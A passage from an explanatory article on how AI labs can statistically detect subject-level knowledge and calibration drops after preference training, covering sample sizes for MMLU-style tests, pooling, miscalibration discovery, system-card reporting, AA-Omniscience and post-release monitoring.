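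$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\text{alarm}}\sqrt{s} + z_{\text{power}}\sqrt{s-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_{\text{alarm}}$ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, known as 80% power, $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.842. So

$$n = \frac{(1.96\times 0.3162 + 0.842\times 0.3148)^2}{0.0009} \approx 870.$$

A lab that tests 57 subjects, as in MMLU, must also correct for false alarms. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 57 to give 0.088% for each subject. This raises $z_{\text{alarm}}$ to 3.327 and the requirement to about 1,930 questions per subject. A lab that tests only for falls would need about 685 questions for one subject, or 1,750 each for 57.

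The result depends heavily on how many items change:

| Items that change | Questions needed, one subject | Questions needed per subject, 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 960 |
| 10% | 870 | 1,930 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 3,860 |
| 30% | 2,610 | 5,790 |

A share of 10% may be optimistic, since about 20% of an unchanged model's MMLU-Pro results flipped when Kübler and colleagues ran it with a little randomness. Repeating each question reduces this noise and takes only computing time, whereas adding new questions takes specialists' time.

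Finding no significant fall in accuracy does not show that accuracy held steady. If accuracy on 870 questions falls by one point and 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1. For dangerous subjects, a lab could release a model only if the interval rules out a fall of more than three points, a test this model would narrowly fail.

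### What MMLU can detect

MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions, but half its subjects have 173 or fewer. Only professional law, with 1,534 questions, and moral scenarios, with 895, have at least 870, and no subject has as many as 1,930.

The table shows the smallest net fall that a paired test would have an 80% chance of detecting. It assumes that 3.5% of items change from wrong to right, and that the percentage changing from right to wrong is 3.5% plus the net fall. The figures for the smallest subjects are rough.

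| MMLU subject | Questions | Smallest detectable fall, tested alone | Among 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical genetics | 100 | 12 points | 22 points |
| Virology | 166 | 8.5 points | 15 points |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 6.1 points | 10.5 points |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 2.2 points | 3.4 points |

MMLU can therefore detect a collapse in virology but not a moderate decline. MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options, has about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, or roughly 860 per subject. That is about enough to detect a three-point fall in one average subject if 10% of answers switch between right and wrong, but testing all 14 subjects together would require about 1,560 questions in each.

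### False alarms, missed drops and pooling

A strict threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real drops. If nothing has changed in any of 57 subjects, a lab that uses the ordinary 5% threshold should expect one or two apparent drops. If the subjects' results are independent, the chance of at least one is 76%. The Bonferroni correction cuts that chance to under 3%. But with 870 questions per subject, it lowers the chance of detecting a real three-point drop from 80% to 30%.

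A lab can use fewer questions by retesting only the subjects flagged in an initial screen. It screens every subject with 870 questions at the ordinary threshold, then retests each flagged subject with 870 new ones. A false alarm now requires a subject to cross the threshold by chance in both tests, so the chance of one anywhere in the 57 subjects is under 4%. The lab detects a real three-point fall 64% of the time, or 78% if it doubles the number of questions in the retest. Screening takes about 50,000 questions and each retest adds one or two thousand, compared with 110,000 for testing every subject to the corrected standard.

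False alarms are also fairly cheap to check. In a subject with 870 questions, a 6.5% loss rate means about 57 lost answers. A specialist who spends five minutes on each would finish in under five hours, which costs about $1,200 at the $250 an hour that Meta's lab paid its experts. Missing a drop in the accuracy of drug advice could do far more damage, so a lab should probably accept more false alarms in medicine.

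Pooling related subjects makes a moderate decline easier to detect. MMLU's six clearly medical subjects (professional medicine, clinical knowledge, college medicine, virology, anatomy and medical genetics) have 1,111 questions in total. If accuracy falls by three points in all six, with 10% of items changing, a pooled test has an 89% chance of detecting the decline. A test of professional medicine alone has a 35% chance, and a test of medical genetics alone has about a 15% chance. Pooling also reduces the number of tests, so each one needs a smaller correction for multiple comparisons.

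But pooling can also hide a drop. If virology alone falls by ten points, the pooled medical score falls by 1.5 points, which the test would miss more often than not. A lab can guard against this by testing the pool for moderate falls and each subject for large ones.

### Weak spots without a subject label

Some weak spots don't match any subject on the lab's list. A model might be overconfident about drug doses for children, for example, but not about pharmacology in general. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for such regions without using labels. They define a "miscalibration field", which gives the expected gap between correctness and confidence for each question $x$:

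$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,\big].$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $f$ is the model's confidence. A negative value means overconfidence.

A single answer says little about the field. If a model answers with 70% confidence, the gap is +0.3 when it is right and −0.7 when it is wrong, however well calibrated it may be. The method therefore averages the gaps $r_i$ of similar questions:

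$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_i(x)\, r_i}{\sum_i K_i(x)}, \qquad K_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The function $\phi$ maps each question to a point in space, and the weight $K_i$ shrinks with distance, at a rate set by $\sigma$. If three neighbours have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and gaps of −0.8, −0.7 and +0.3, the estimate is −1.11/1.6, or about −0.69. A real estimate would use many more neighbours.

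Deciding which questions count as similar is the difficult part. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train $\phi$ to maximize the average of $\hat\delta^2$. If a region mixes questions where the model is underconfident by 0.1 with as many where it is overconfident by 0.1, the gaps cancel and $\hat\delta^2$ is zero. Separating the two kinds raises it to 0.01. Maximizing this average without a limit would put every question in its own region and treat differences due to chance as patterns, so the training penalizes points with too few neighbours. They choose settings such as $\sigma$ by checking whether correcting the model's confidence with $\hat\delta$ improves the Brier score on separate questions.

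In an artificial dataset with three hidden clusters, the estimate correlated at 0.95 with the true field. The researchers then tested 12 models from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MedMCQA (medical exam questions), and HH-RLHF, where the models predicted which of two replies a person had preferred.

The method divided each test into overconfident, underconfident and well-calibrated regions. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and test, calibration error in the worse of the two miscalibrated regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. Those regions held 41% of the test questions on average, so the method found broad patterns more than small pockets such as questions about children's doses. Other combinations were about equally overconfident throughout the test. In several model families, the larger models had more uneven calibration.

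Correcting confidence separately in each region reduced calibration error in both kinds of miscalibrated region and left it about the same on questions that were already well calibrated. Corrections based on confidence alone, such as a single temperature, improved overall calibration but often made it worse on the well-calibrated questions.

All 12 were base models, so the results don't show the effects of preference training. The researchers chose them partly because assistants' confidence tends to cover a narrower range. If an assistant gives nearly every answer close to 100% confidence, the field mostly shows where it makes mistakes, which could still be useful.

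A lab could look for the effects of preference training by estimating the field before and after it. It could also map the change in accuracy by replacing the gaps with −1 for lost items, +1 for gained items and 0 for the rest. The paper tests neither idea. The lab would need new questions to confirm any region found this way, because the method searches for the largest differences.

### What labs publish

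Current system cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, include some results by field. Readers' excerpts from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list separate Mythos 5 scores for health (62.7%), organic chemistry (90.1%) and patent questions (79.8%). The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes progress in broader areas such as coding and scientific reasoning. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says hallucination is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

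A score of 90.1% in organic chemistry helps a chemist choose a model, but it doesn't show whether preference training raised or lowered the score.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card for GPT-6 Astra does not give the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026). Without that number, an outsider cannot calculate how large a change must be for the test to detect it.

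Chen and colleagues' report on Thomson Reuters' Thomson model is more useful because it lists the model's scores by field next to those of the Qwen model it was built from. The overall average rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, but factuality fell from 76.2% to 73.7%. The comparison covers all of Thomson's training, so it can't isolate the effect of the preference stage. A lab could publish a similar table for the checkpoints just before and just after preference training, along with the number of questions and which answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

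### Tests of knowledge by field

The broadest independent test of knowledge by field is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and maths. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it.

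Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero, and the best model depended on the field. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but seventh in science. Models with similar averages can have different strengths, but the comparison doesn't show which stage of training produced those differences.

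Scores have since risen sharply, although the questions have changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, after the company dropped those that had become too easy and added new ones. The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't answer fully correctly, and it declined or partly answered the rest.

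Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that probably declines most questions, had the third-lowest, at 8%. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, so a lab should read the rate alongside accuracy.

AA-Omniscience is too small to serve as a release check for narrow subjects. Its 3,000 questions cover 42 topics, an average of 71 per topic. Its six fields average 500 questions each, enough to detect a fall in accuracy of about four points in one field under the assumptions in the MMLU table. The questions are all in English, and OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the original set, which could favour related models.

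### Saturated and leaked questions

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis has already dropped MMLU-Pro from its main index.

A saturated test can still register losses, but it tends to understate them. Suppose preference training lowers the log-odds of every right answer in a subject by 1. Accuracy then falls from 99% to 97% on a question the model almost always got right, but from 70% to 46% on a harder one. Very hard questions are insensitive too, because accuracy that starts at 5% can fall by at most 5 points. A release check should therefore include many questions of medium difficulty.

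To check for subject-level drops, a lab should select questions by how well other models answer them, which is safer than keeping only the questions that the earlier checkpoint answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were lucky, so the later checkpoint would seem to have got worse even if its knowledge had not changed.

Leaked questions can distort the comparison between checkpoints. If a question and its answer appeared in the pretraining text, both checkpoints may have memorized the answer, and the later one may still get it right even if it has become worse at related questions. If the question appeared in the preference data, only the later checkpoint benefits, which could hide a real drop.

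Private questions reduce this risk, but they make results harder for outsiders to verify. Artificial Analysis compromises by publishing a sample of its questions. When it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, the average scores of 86 models on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points. The public sample was new, so the small gap mainly shows that the sample was representative. If models later do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage is the likely reason. Jackson and colleagues warn that their original public sample of 600 questions was too small to give reliable results by field.

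A private test set can also give inflated scores even if it hasn't leaked. If a lab tests 20 candidate models on the same pharmacology questions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be partly luck. The lab should therefore not use the reserved questions to choose which model to release.

### Monitoring after release

Some drops will appear only after release, because users ask about things the lab didn't expect. To catch these, the lab can have specialists or another model check a sample of real answers in each subject. OpenAI does something similar for health. According to Dataconomy, it reported that the rate of health answers flagged for factual problems fell by 71% over two months of live traffic. This is encouraging, but the rate can also fall because users ask easier questions or the checker misses more errors.

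Monitoring needs large samples because the questions differ from month to month, which rules out a paired test. If checkers normally flag 2% of pharmacology answers, detecting a rise to 3% takes about 3,800 answers from before the change and another 3,800 from after it, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power. A popular assistant could generate this many answers quickly, even in a rare subject. Rerunning the private questions every month would help distinguish changes in the model from changes in what users ask.

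If a drop can't be repaired at once, the company could send questions in that subject to an older model or a person. Telling the model about its weakness may not be enough. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested 16 models on tasks that included their weak subjects. Giving the models their own calibration scores did not significantly reduce how often they attempted a task and got it wrong. When an outside system used the scores to restrict what the models could do alone, the rate fell from 60% to 14%. Part of that improvement is automatic, because a task that the model hands over doesn't count as a failure. The company still needs a person or another model that can answer the question correctly.
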